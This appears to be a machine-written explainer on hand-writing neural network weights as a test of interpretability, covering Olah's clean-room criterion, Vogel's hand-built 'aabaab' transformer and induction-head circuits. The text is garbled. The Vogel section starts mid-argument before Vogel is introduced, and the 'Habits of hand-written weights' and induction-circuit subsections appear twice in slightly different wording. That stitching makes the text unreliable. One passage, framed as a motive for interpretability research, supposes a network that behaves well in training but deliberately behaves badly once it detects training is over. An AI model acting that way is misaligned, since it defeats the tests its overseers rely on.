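# Hand-writing a network's weights as a test of mechanistic understanding

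## The idea that understanding a circuit means being able to write its weights

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. A typical claim is that certain units detect curves by adding up short pieces of line. Such claims are easy to make but hard to check, so some of the researchers who make them have proposed a demanding test. Anyone who understands part of a network, they argue, should be able to write that part's weights without copying them and get the same behaviour.

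Researchers wrote network weights by hand long before anyone used this as a test of understanding. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, recall that McCulloch and Pitts, in the early days of the field, set every connection of their small networks themselves so that the networks would compute logical functions. They knew how their networks worked because they had built them. Modern networks perform far better, but their weights are set by training, so researchers have to work out from the finished weights how the networks work. Writing the weights by hand tests whether they have succeeded.

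### Weights, neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is a stack of layers, each containing many neurons. A neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the layer below by its weights, adds up the products and, in the most common kind, outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve the network's answers. The file that stores them doesn't record what each one is for. In networks that process images, the connection between two neurons is usually a small grid of weights, say five by five, applied at every place in the image, so each weight has a position in the grid.

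Much of the present vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI essay about InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The essay defines a feature as a function of the input that outputs a single number, such as how strongly a patch of the picture resembles a curve at a given tilt. Inside the network, a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, often just one neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In one example, a neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 detects cars using window features at the top of the patch it covers and wheel features at the bottom. Once you know what the neurons at both ends stand for, you can read the weights between them as a description of where a car's windows and wheels should appear.

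Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The car detector offers a clue to how a neuron comes to have several meanings, because the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. A layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles to each other, but for exponentially many at nearly right angles, so a network can hold more features than it has neurons if the features overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture. But it makes weights much harder to write by hand, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them serves twenty-five connections at once.

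This problem affects even the best-studied part of InceptionV1. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. These are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Gorton found more curve detectors, which filled gaps in the family that researchers had identified by studying single neurons.

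### Attention heads and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its own result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, but whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless a layer in between deletes it.

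An attention head is the component that moves information from one token's vector to another's. Its whole operation fits in one line:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K\, x)$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, and $h(x)_i$ is what the head adds at position *i*. The attention pattern *A* is a table in which $A_{ij}$ is position *j*'s share of the sum for position *i*, and the softmax turns raw scores into positive shares that add up to one. The four matrices called *W* contain the head's weights, but they affect its output only through two products. $W_Q^T W_K$, the QK matrix, scores every pair of positions, which determines where the head reads from. $W_O W_V$, the OV matrix, determines what it copies from there and in what form. A person can therefore work out and write the weights for each job separately. Papers from late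 2026 such as *Same Fix, Different Weights* still start from this division. Transformers also have layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers. Elhage and colleagues left these out of most of their analysis because they had had much less success in understanding them.

### Where the test comes from

In 2020, when many researchers doubted that single neurons track anything so easy to name, *Zoom In* gave seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. Each of these neurons responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, at its own orientation. Images optimised to excite the neurons show curves, as do the photographs that excite them most. The neurons also respond as expected to artificially drawn curves, and when one rotates a photograph, one detector gradually stops firing while the detector for the next orientation starts. The other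 three arguments rest on the weights. The fifth is that one can read a curve-detecting procedure off the incoming weights, and the sixth is that later neurons that use the curve detectors respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals. For the seventh, Olah and colleagues did "a cleanroom reimplementation, hand setting all weights", which significantly mimicked the original neurons. They noted that the seven arguments do not fully exclude some rare other stimulus that also makes the neurons fire.

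Olah gave the seventh argument a more prominent place in slides from the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. After showing a series of circuits, he asks, "How do we know we aren't fooling ourselves?" and gives two answers. One is to edit the network and check whether it fails in the expected way. Without its detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that face right. The other is the clean-room reimplementation, in which a small Python program filled in all the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) later published it in *Curve Circuits* as an "artificial artificial neural network".

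The fullest statement dates from 2021. Olah, who had by then left OpenAI to help found the AI company Anthropic, wrote the interpretability part of a request for research proposals by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The goal that Olah sets in *Interpretability* is to "fully reverse engineer" some modern network, and he lists ways to make that phrase precise:

- One has a theory of what every neuron does and can prove it by induction. For each neuron, if one takes the theories of the previous layer as given, the weights produce the feature that the theory claims.
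- One has a theory that explains every parameter. In the grid of weights from InceptionV1's wheel detector to its car detector, for example, only the lower entries should be positive, since that is where a car's wheels are. Ideally the theory would also predict parameters that nobody has looked at yet, or the effects of changing them.
- One can write weights by hand that reproduce the network, working from the theory alone and "without consulting the original".

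All of these apply to parts of a network as well as to the whole, and Olah judged that work on the curve circuits had roughly achieved all of them. He did not claim this for whole networks. No one at the time fully understood any non-trivial network. InceptionV1 came closest, with about 30% of its neurons reverse engineered. In an interview that year, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he called the ability to hand-write the weights of a chunk of network "a very high standard for understanding systems".

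An earlier version of this idea is the sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand", which was on the physicist Richard Feynman's last blackboard at Caltech when he died in 1988. Caltech Archives' *Richard Feynman’s blackboard at time of his death* (1988) records a photograph of the board, and Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology* describes how often synthetic biologists quote the sentence. Feynman's sentence implies that anyone who understands a thing can create it, but the test also needs the converse, that anyone who can create a thing understands it. That does not follow, because people often build things they do not understand, including trained neural networks. How much a successful rewrite of the weights shows therefore depends on what counts as success and on what the builder looked at while writing them.

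### What "it works" can mean

A researcher who writes a set of weights from her theory of the car detector can claim, at the weakest, that her version responds to cars. That claim doesn't depend on how the original works. Mehta and colleagues had AI coding agents write transformer weights without any training for thirteen algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, all 26 runs reached 100% accuracy on examples that the agent had not seen. For the greatest common divisor, the agent's weights carry out a method that goes back to Euclid, which repeatedly replaces the larger of two numbers with their difference until one of them is zero. A network trained on the same problem might use a quite different method, and the hand-written network's perfect score is no evidence either way.

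She claims more if she says that her version behaves like the original, mistakes included. If the trained detector also fires for tractors and misses cars seen from above, hers should too. Shared mistakes are some evidence that two systems work alike inside, though a control is needed because some inputs may be hard for any system. Two systems that are always right give the same answers however differently they work. Mehta and colleagues had a second session of the agent rebuild each hand-written model from a short description. On language tasks such as sorting sentences into positive and negative, where the models make errors, the rebuilt models' predictions correlated at 0.74 with those of the originals, against 0.51 for a control that worked without the description. On the algorithmic tasks, the original and rebuilt models were both perfect, so their answers could not show whether they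 worked alike. Their sizes were more informative, since the rebuilt models had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, and the controls had 2,043 times as many.

A third claim is that the rewrite works inside the original network, in place of the part it imitates. The drop-in test checks this. Later layers of InceptionV1 build circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes from the curve detectors' outputs, and their weights are tuned to the size and pattern of those outputs, including faint ones that a tidy rewrite may leave out. Because of superposition, some dog neurons also carry part of the car feature, so replacing one with a detector for dogs alone removes some of the network's information about cars. In a transformer, a rewritten head must add its result to the residual stream along the same directions that later layers read from. A rewrite can therefore work very well on its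 own and still fail this test, and the failure points to something the theory left out.

Finally, the weights themselves may match, which comes close to the second item on Olah's list, a theory good enough to predict parameters. Taken literally, this is too strict a test for a transformer. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, does not change the model's behaviour. Two transformers can thus differ in nearly every weight and compute the same thing. A rotation does not change the product of the matrices along a path, so a fair comparison looks at these products. If one layer writes with $W_{out}$ and a later one reads with $W_{in}$, a rotation *R* changes them to $RW_{out}$ and $W_{in}R^T$, and their product is still $W_{in}R^T R W_{out} = W_{in}W_{out}$. The problem is milder in InceptionV1, because the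 step that sets negative totals to zero acts on each neuron separately and so ties the computation to individual neurons.

A rewrite whose weights exactly match the original's also passes the other three tests. Those three are only loosely ordered, since a rewrite can pass the drop-in test and still differ from the original in ways that happen not to affect later layers.

### The clean-room condition

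Copying the weights easily meets all of these standards. Someone who duplicates the car detector's weights gets the right answers, the same mistakes, a flawless replacement and identical numbers without learning anything. This is why Olah's list rules out consulting the original. The term "clean room" comes from engineering, where one team writes down what a program does and a second team, which has never seen the code, builds a new program from that description.

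Interpretability researchers can rarely write a circuit's weights without having seen the originals, since their theory usually comes from studying them. Olah acknowledges that predicting parameters without observing them is tricky, because not observing them makes it harder to develop the theory. The test can still require researchers to write the new weights from the theory rather than copy the numbers. In practice, this is a matter of degree. A researcher might go back to the original once to set the overall strength of a grid of weights, again for the ratio between its centre and its edge, and then for each entry in turn, and at some point in this process the rewrite becomes a copy.

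In the rebuilding experiment of Mehta and colleagues, the agent described each finished network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt it from only that description and the task. On all thirteen algorithmic tasks the rebuilt networks scored 100% on new examples, and on the language tasks they lost about 1.4 points of accuracy on average. This is easier than rebuilding the trained networks that interest interpretability researchers, because the originals were hand-written under instructions to keep them understandable. A 200-word description may not be enough to rebuild a trained network.

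A rebuilder may also draw on what it already knew. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small image classifiers as plain text and asked what data they came from. It correctly named CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset of small pictures of vehicles and animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the network's ten outputs, the model still worked out from the weights which outputs belonged together, but it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted because it had named them from memory of the dataset's standard order.

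Someone could also write a circuit's weights by trial and error. Ahmed warns that an edit to a network's weights may improve its score because somebody searched for it, not because anybody understood the network. Two experiments in *Same Fix, Different Weights* guard against this by limiting Claude to between 5 and 50 batches of test runs and forbidding search loops over the weights.

### Why predicting behaviour is not enough

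Predicting what a network will do is easier than rewriting it, and prediction suffices for many purposes. People can predict a network's behavior without examining its internals, by running it on many examples or training a second network to imitate it. Olah wants something harder because he distinguishes known safety problems from unknown ones. Testing catches known problems, which developers can anticipate or easily observe, but developers can't write tests for failures they haven't thought of. A network may also behave well on everything that resembles its training data and badly elsewhere, in the extreme case deliberately, because it can detect that training is over. Tests of ordinary software also miss failures, and programmers find some of them by reading the code. Olah compares a network's parameters to the assembly instructions of a complex program, and hopes that people could review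 the algorithm behind them in the same way.

A verbal explanation of a circuit can sound complete while leaving out details needed to write its weights. "Wheels at the bottom, windows at the top," for example, doesn't specify how much a wheel counts relative to a window, how far down the bottom begins, or what effect a wheel at the top should have. Anyone writing the weights has to settle each of these with a number.

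The obvious alternative test is to edit the trained network. Olah and colleagues relied on it in 2020 when they called circuits falsifiable, on the grounds that if you understand a circuit, you should be able to predict what changes when you edit its weights. A year later Olah was more guarded, writing that some parameters have simple effects of this kind but often they do not, even when one fully understands the part in question. A rewrite that runs on its own avoids this difficulty because its behavior does not depend on how the rest of the network reacts, whereas the result of the drop-in test does.

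The test is also limited to cases where somebody can state the algorithm. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested whether OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits, in a single reply and without access to the images. Its networks got about 49% right, compared with about 10% for guessing, but this was still far short of what training achieves. Astra did better with simple video games, where a few rules such as "track the ball, move under it" already play well. Knowing roughly what a digit looks like does not provide a procedure for recognising it, so an interpretability researcher who wants to rewrite part of a digit classifier first has to extract the procedure from the trained network.

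Olah thought the narrowness was worth accepting. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he described the study of small pieces as an "epistemic foundation" because people can objectively understand what is going on in them, in a field where misunderstanding is easy. He acknowledged that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood at that point had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

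## Writing a small transformer by hand, from a repeating pattern to induction heads

If the 1024s in the queries were 1s, the two latest of five letters would each get about 0.24 of the attention and the other three 0.17 each, so older letters would affect the average. The network reads only the last five letters, so the check's 27 predictions on a long "aabaab" text involve only six different inputs, and the weakened network gets all six right. But it fails on "baa", where the average drops to 0.48, just under the one half needed to predict b. Another of Vogel's demonstrations, which continues the text from "ba", would have exposed the mistake at the second new letter.

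### Habits of hand-written weights

Unlike a trained network, this one has only 26 nonzero parameters out of 344, and each of those is 1, −1, 1024 or −1024.

The weights are easy to read because the one-hot encoding gives each position and each letter its own coordinate. A weight in the row for position 2 concerns only position 2. Five positions, two letters and one spare coordinate fit in eight dimensions, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 coordinates for the tokens alone. Elhage and colleagues report that the residual streams of real models have between hundreds and tens of thousands of dimensions, which different layers have to share.

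Large constants such as 1024 make the softmax put almost all the attention on the highest-scoring positions, so the person writing the weights can do the arithmetic in halves and whole numbers. The head can write its result to the empty coordinate without changing anything else. Keeping track of what each coordinate holds becomes tedious in larger networks, and compilers such as Tracr do it automatically.

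Vogel removed layer normalisation because it would have turned the ones and zeros into 1.73 and −0.58. Setting its parameters to the right values could have reversed this, but deleting it was easier. Someone who wants to put a hand-written part into an existing trained network can't delete the normalisation.

### An induction circuit with two heads

In a text such as A B C A, where the letters now stand for any tokens, an induction circuit predicts B because B followed A the last time. A single attention layer can't do this reliably, because a head scores two positions using only what their vectors contain, and before the first layer the vector at B contains nothing about the A before it. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) compared one-layer and two-layer transformers on artificial text in which certain trigger characters always had the same successor within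 one sequence, but a different one in the next. In predicting those successors, a trained two-layer transformer reached over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

The remedy is to have a head in the first layer write each token's predecessor into the token's own vector. Let $t_k$ be the direction that marks token *k*, $p_i$ the direction that marks position *i*, $r_k$ a direction meaning "the token before this one was *k*", and $u_k$ the direction that raises the score for predicting *k*. In a layout like Vogel's, each of these is a separate coordinate. The previous-token head then has the QK and OV matrices

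$$W_Q^T W_K = \lambda \sum_i p_i\, p_{i-1}^T, \qquad W_O W_V = \sum_k r_k\, t_k^T$$

and the induction head in the second layer has

$$W_Q^T W_K = \mu \sum_k t_k\, r_k^T, \qquad W_O W_V = \gamma \sum_k u_k\, t_k^T$$

Each term is an outer product of two vectors. In a QK matrix, $p_i\,p_{i-1}^T$ adds λ to the score when the query comes from position *i* and the key from position *i* − 1. In an OV matrix, $r_k\,t_k^T$ maps token *k* to "preceded by *k*". Apart from the layout, the circuit has three free numbers, λ, μ and γ.

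The previous-token head, with a large λ, processes the sequence A B C A by writing "preceded by A" at B, "preceded by B" at C and "preceded by C" at the last A. The induction head at the last A gives a score of μ to any position whose predecessor was A. Assuming for now that the slot for the predecessor of the first A is empty, only B qualifies, so the head attends to B and copies it to the output.

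Theia Vogel's blog post *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* presents a complete transformer with 344 parameters. Vogel chose all of them in one evening, to understand what the parts of attention do. She was not imitating a trained network, so a perfect score shows only that the network does its task. It is still a good first example because every step from the rule to the numbers is visible. A slightly larger example is a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated sequence. Trained language models contain similar pairs, so one can compare the hand-written weights with trained ones.

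### A network that continues "aabaab"

The text repeats "aab", giving "aabaabaab". Vogel first considered "ababab", but in that pattern the current letter determines the next one, so the network would not need the letters' positions. In "aabaab", the next letter depends on the last two, since b follows aa and a follows ab or ba.

The network reads at most five letters and represents each by a vector of eight coordinates, numbered 0 to 7. Coordinates 0 to 4 mark the letter's position, coordinate 5 marks an a, coordinate 6 marks a b, and coordinate 7 is 0 until the attention head writes to it. A b in the third position starts out as (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The network has one attention head and no layer of ordinary neurons. Vogel also removed layer normalisation, a rescaling step that standard transformers apply at every layer.

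The head multiplies each position's vector by three sets of weights to get a query, a key and a value. The score for a pair of positions is the dot product of one position's query and the other's key.

- The key weights copy coordinates 0 to 4, so a letter's key is its position.
- The query weights put 1024 in the coordinate of the letter's own position and another 1024 in the coordinate of the position before it.
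- The value weights put 1 in coordinate 7 for an a and −1 for a b.

The standard formula divides scores by the square root of 8, so the two latest positions score about 362 and all earlier ones score 0. After the softmax, the two latest positions get half of the attention each. The head's output, *r*, is the average of their two values, which comes to 1 after aa and to 0 after ab or ba. A last set of weights, the output projection, turns *r* into a score for each letter:

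$$\text{score}(a) = 1024\,(1 - r), \qquad \text{score}(b) = 1024\, r$$

The network adds these scores to coordinates 5 and 6 and reads its prediction off the same two coordinates. They already contain the input letter, because each layer adds to the residual stream and does not replace it. This leftover 1 favours repeating the current letter, and the factor of 1024 drowns it out. For "aabaa" the numbers are:

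| Position | Letter | Attends to | *r* | Final score for a | Final score for b | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | a | 1 | 1 | 1024 | b |
| 1 | a | a, a | 1 | 1 | 1024 | b |
| 2 | b | a, b | 0 | 1024 | 1 | a |
| 3 | a | b, a | 0 | 1025 | 0 | a |
| 4 | a | a, a | 1 | 1 | 1024 | b |

The prediction in the top row is a guess, since either letter can follow a lone a. The rest are correct.

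Vogel left out the case of bb, which never occurs in the pattern, and marked it as an error, but the weights still produce an output for it. Both values are −1, so *r* is −1, the score for a is 2048, the score for b (counting the leftover 1) is −1023, and the network predicts a with near certainty. Given "bbbbb", it continues "aabaabaaba", which Vogel presents as recovery from bad input, although the weights were not designed to do this. Vogel explains that the network should predict b only if the two letters are identical, and a reader who applied that rule to every pair would expect b after bb. The weights follow a narrower rule, predicting b after two a's or after an a that begins the text, and a after everything else.

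The value of 1024 is far larger than the task needs, but Vogel's accuracy check would not have caught a value that was too small. If the 1024s in the queries were 1s, the two latest of the five letters would get about 0.24 of the attention each and the other three 0.17 each, so older letters would affect the average. In the check, the network predicts 27 letters of a long "aabaab" text. Since it reads only the last five letters, these predictions involve just six different inputs, and the weakened network gets all six right. It fails on "baa", where the average drops to 0.48, just under the one half needed to predict b. Another of Vogel's demonstrations, continuing the text from "ba", would have gone wrong at the second new letter.

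### Habits of hand-written weights

Only 26 of the 344 parameters are nonzero, and each of those is 1, −1, 1024 or −1024, unlike the weights that training produces.

One-hot coordinates, one for each position and letter, make the weights easy to read, because a weight in the row for position 2 concerns only position 2. Five positions, two letters and one spare coordinate fit in eight dimensions, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 coordinates for the tokens alone. Elhage and colleagues say the residual streams of real models have between hundreds and tens of thousands of dimensions, which all the layers have to share.

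Large constants such as 1024 saturate the softmax, so attention becomes a hard choice and the person writing the weights can reason in halves and whole numbers. The head can write its result to the empty coordinate without disturbing anything else. Keeping track of what each coordinate holds becomes tedious in larger networks, and compilers such as Tracr do this automatically.

Vogel removed layer normalisation because it would have turned the ones and zeros into 1.73 and −0.58. The layer's own parameters could have reversed the effect, but deleting it was easier. Someone putting a hand-written part into an existing trained network can't delete it.

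### An induction circuit with two heads

In a text such as A B C A, where the letters stand for any tokens, an induction circuit predicts B because B followed A the last time A appeared. A single attention layer can't do this reliably. A head scores two positions using only what their vectors contain, and before the first attention layer the vector at B contains nothing about the A before it. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) compared one-layer and two-layer transformers on artificial text in which certain trigger characters always had the same successor within a sequence, but could have different successors in different sequences. A trained two-layer transformer predicted those successors with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

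The remedy is to have a head in the first layer write each token's predecessor into the token's own vector. Let $t_k$ be the direction that marks token *k*, $p_i$ the direction that marks position *i*, $r_k$ a direction meaning "the token before this one was *k*", and $u_k$ the direction that raises the score for predicting *k*. In a layout like Vogel's, each of these is a separate coordinate. The previous-token head then has the QK and OV matrices

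$$W_Q^T W_K = \lambda \sum_i p_i\, p_{i-1}^T, \qquad W_O W_V = \sum_k r_k\, t_k^T$$

and the induction head in the second layer has

$$W_Q^T W_K = \mu \sum_k t_k\, r_k^T, \qquad W_O W_V = \gamma \sum_k u_k\, t_k^T$$

Each term in these matrices is an outer product of two vectors. In a QK matrix, $p_i\,p_{i-1}^T$ adds λ to the attention score when the query comes from position *i* and the key from position *i* − 1. In an OV matrix, $r_k\,t_k^T$ maps token *k* to the vector for "preceded by *k*". Apart from the layout, the circuit has three free parameters, λ, μ and γ.

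On the sequence A B C A, with a large λ, the previous-token head writes "preceded by A" at B, "preceded by B" at C and "preceded by C" at the last A. The induction head at the last A gives a score of μ to any position whose predecessor was A. Assuming for now that the first A's predecessor slot is empty, only B qualifies, so the head attends to B and copies it to the output.

How sharply it attends depends on μ and on the length of the text. With one match among *n* positions, and a score of 0 everywhere else, the match gets the share

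$$\frac{e^{\mu}}{e^{\mu} + n - 1}$$

of the attention. For μ = 5 and four positions this is 148.4/151.4, or 0.98. Among 1,000 positions the same strength gives the match only 0.13, and getting back to 0.98 takes a strength of about 10.8. The required strength grows with the logarithm of the length, so doubling a long text adds about 0.7.

A hand-writer could set μ to 1024 so that sequence length is no longer a concern, but such a large constant also magnifies small errors. Suppose B followed one earlier A and D followed another, and the previous-token head, whose attention leaks a little, has written "preceded by A" with strength 0.98 at B and 0.96 at D. At μ = 10.8, the induction head splits its attention between them about 55 to 45, which is reasonable. At μ = 1024, the scores differ by about 20, and practically all of the attention goes to B.

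The previous-token head also fills the slot at the first A. Attention shares have to add up to 1, and the first token can attend only to itself, so the head writes "preceded by A" there. The last A then has two matches, gives each of them 0.497 of its attention, and predicts A as strongly as B. Putting a start token before the text fixes this, because the first A then has a predecessor that matches nothing. With the start token as a fifth position, B gets 0.97 of the last A's attention at μ = 5.

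A start token also helps when the current token has not occurred before. In that case nothing matches, all scores are 0, and the circuit as written copies an even blend of the entire text. Elhage and colleagues observed that the induction heads in their trained models instead attend to the start token and do nothing. A hand-written circuit can do the same if the start token has a fixed score of its own and is left out of the OV matrix. In a text of 1,000 positions, the fixed score has to be about 10.8 for the start token to get 0.98 of the attention when nothing matches. A real match then needs a score of about 14.7 to get 0.98 of the attention.

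The constant γ sets how strongly the circuit can override the network's other predictions. If another part of the network gives B a probability of 0.001 after A, based on ordinary statistics, raising it to 0.9 takes a γ of about 9.1. No single value suits every case, since a repetition is sometimes a coincidence. Bietti and colleagues found that their trained network usually followed the induction head, but tended to follow ordinary statistics when the copied token was already among the most likely by those statistics.

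Matching on one token is also crude. In the text "x A p y A q x A", the circuit gives p and q equal attention, even though the last A follows an x, as does the A before p. Elhage and colleagues found that some two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends further back than one token, presumably so that induction heads can match longer stretches. A hand-written version needs a third head that records the token two places back, which the induction head also compares with the token before the current one. If each match adds 5 to the score, p scores 10 and q scores 5, so p gets 0.99 of the attention.

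### A circuit that uses positions as pointers

In the circuit so far, the early head's output feeds into the later head's keys, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition. Feeding it into the later head's queries instead (Q-composition) can produce the same behaviour, provided that the residual stream contains the tokens' positions.

The early head now matches identical tokens. Its QK matrix contains a term $t_k t_k^T$ for every token, and its OV matrix maps $p_i$, the position it attends to, to a direction $s_i$ meaning "the same token occurred at position *i*". The current position always matches itself, so the QK matrix also needs a penalty, equal to the match strength, for attending to the current position. On A B C A, the head at the last A gives 0.98 of its attention to the first A and writes, in effect, a pointer to position 1. The later head's QK matrix consists of the terms $s_i\,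 p_{i+1}^T$, which turn a pointer to position 1 into attention to position 2, and the head copies the token there, B. With a strength of 5 in both heads, B also gets 0.98 of the later head's attention.

This pointer circuit and the shifted-key circuit give the same output on A B C A, but they make different errors. After A B C, where C is new and there is no start token to attend to, the shifted-key circuit spreads its attention evenly and outputs a third each of A, B and C. The early head in the pointer circuit also spreads its attention evenly, so the pointer is a blend of 1, 2 and 3. The later head shifts this blend by one place, and the circuit outputs about 0.46 each for B and C and 0.09 for A.

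The two circuits also behave differently when the current token has occurred more than once before. If A has occurred twice before in a text of 1,000 positions, the shifted-key circuit with a strength of 10.8 gives each of the two successors 0.49 of its attention, because each matches at full strength. The pointer circuit divides the pointer between two positions, which halves both scores, so each successor gets only about 0.15. A researcher who had only a network's outputs could use cases like these to tell the circuits apart, but she could not do so using short texts where the current token has exactly one earlier occurrence. A working hand-written circuit is therefore poor evidence of which one a network learned in training.

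The pointer circuit can't work in some architectures. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied add position information only to the queries and keys, never to the residual stream, so an OV matrix has no position to copy. The same is true of models that use the popular rotary method. The shifted-key circuit works in both cases because it needs positions only to compute scores. It also doesn't need a table of all position pairs. If the position code consists of sines and cosines, moving one place along the text applies a fixed rotation to the code, and a QK matrix that contains this rotation picks out the previous token at every position.

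### Induction heads in trained networks

Elhage and colleagues found the shifted-key mechanism by studying a trained two-layer model without neuron layers. They tested the model on a random token sequence repeated three times, where statistics about which tokens usually follow which don't help, and its induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier. They also checked the weights. In the hand-written circuit, the path that matches the current token with the predecessors of earlier tokens is μ times the identity matrix, and the path from a copied token to its own prediction is γ times the identity, so all the eigenvalues of both are positive. A positive eigenvalue here means that some combination of tokens raises its own score. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but all the induction heads in the trained model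 were at the extreme positive end for both paths. This is good evidence for the theory, though Elhage and colleagues concede that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores.

The trained model was slightly more complicated than the minimal circuit. Elhage and colleagues first published a diagram in which its induction heads drew on a single first-layer head. They later found a bug in the software that produced the diagram, and the corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The previous-token head also put some attention on the current token and the one two places back.

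Bietti and colleagues compared a trained circuit with its ideal weights one matrix at a time. Their ideal weights are the same sums of pairs, except that random vectors take the place of one-hot coordinates. Random vectors in 128 dimensions, the size they mostly used, typically overlap by about 0.09, so a match strength of 10.8 leaves the scores of the wrong positions scattered by about 1 in either direction. To see which pairs a trained matrix $\hat W$ had learned, they used a memory-recall probe. For an ideal matrix that consists of pairs $(u_i, v_j)$, with *M* the set of pairs, the probe is

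$$R = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_{j'} v_{j'}^T \hat{W} u_i = j\}$$

which is the share of inputs that $\hat W$ sends closer to the right partner than to any other. The probe ignores the size of the match. A matrix can get a perfect 1 while its μ is so small that the head attends almost evenly to everything, so a high score shows that the right associations are there but not that they are strong enough to use.

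To keep the roles of the matrices clear, Bietti and colleagues froze the embeddings and several weight matrices at random values and trained the rest. The model learned these roughly in order from the output end backwards. It learned the induction head's output matrix first, while attention was still spread nearly evenly, because the correct successor is always somewhere in the text when a trigger recurs. The matching matrix tended to come next, and the previous-token matrix came last.

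Some differences from the ideal reflected the training data. The previous-token matrix learned the first 64 of 256 positions much sooner than the rest, probably because the first occurrence of a trigger tends to come early. In a transformer trained on the same triggers in every sequence, the induction head worked only for repetitions of those characters. A hand-written circuit that sums over all tokens would be more general than this head, and so would not imitate it accurately. Late in training, the output matrix also began to compete with the feed-forward layer, which had learned ordinary character statistics, and the recall scores dropped slightly. Bietti and colleagues suggest that their guess about the ideal weights may no longer hold at that stage.

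The three free numbers λ, μ and γ appear again in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* by Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025). They first trained an ordinary two-layer attention-only transformer to look up the label of an item in a list, then multiplied its weights out in terms of tokens and positions. Each layer's matrix had one dominant stripe, on or just below a diagonal, with some noise around it. A sum of pairs looks like this when drawn as a grid.

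They then analysed a simplified model with 28*D*² parameters, where *D* is the length of an item's vector. They proved that if training starts from zero and the data have no preferred direction, gradient descent can move the weights along only 19 directions, whatever the model's size. In experiments, only three of the 19 coordinates grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it (the job of λ), another makes the query attend to the label whose item matches (μ), and the third copies that label to the output (γ). When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the circuit formed much as before, but slightly faster. They also proved that the time the circuit takes to form grows with the square of the context length. Someone writing the weights by hand can handle a longer context by making a constant slightly larger.

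The hand-written weights match the trained ones about as closely as one could hope, but the simplified model makes this easy. It has one head per layer, no neurons, and separate space in the residual stream for each layer's output, which amounts to giving every kind of information its own coordinates, as Vogel did.

Training builds an induction head only if the data is suitable, whereas writing the weights by hand requires no training data. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that a simple equation in batch size and context size predicts when the heads form, regardless of model size. The heads also need text in which pairs of tokens recur often and reliably enough.

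The two-head circuit is a simplification of what happens in ordinary language models. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) contrasts it with a small trained model whose induction circuit has five heads: two previous-token heads, two induction heads and one that attends to the current token. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism is even more complex in models that have more layers and include neurons. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the evidence for induction heads in large models is mainly behavioural, so their weights may not resemble the neat sums of pairs.

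*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes a search for the training examples that strengthen induction heads. The search worked less well when it measured only whether a head attends to the right position, and not what the head then copies, so the OV half of the circuit matters in practice as well as in theory. The paper also found that the heads of a larger model adjust to one another. In a model of 14 million parameters, the heads' induction scores shifted by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In a model of 160 million, some heads weakened considerably while others grew stronger, apparently to compensate.

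*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction scores between 0.869 and 0.978 for the best heads of eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Removing the top induction head damaged the models' ability to copy from context, but removing the neuron layer at the same depth did comparable damage or more. In one model with 70 million parameters, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the neuron layer and by 1.41 without the head. A neuron layer does many jobs, so deleting it may break copying even if its neurons take no part in induction. Still, a hand-written circuit without neurons can't explain this result.

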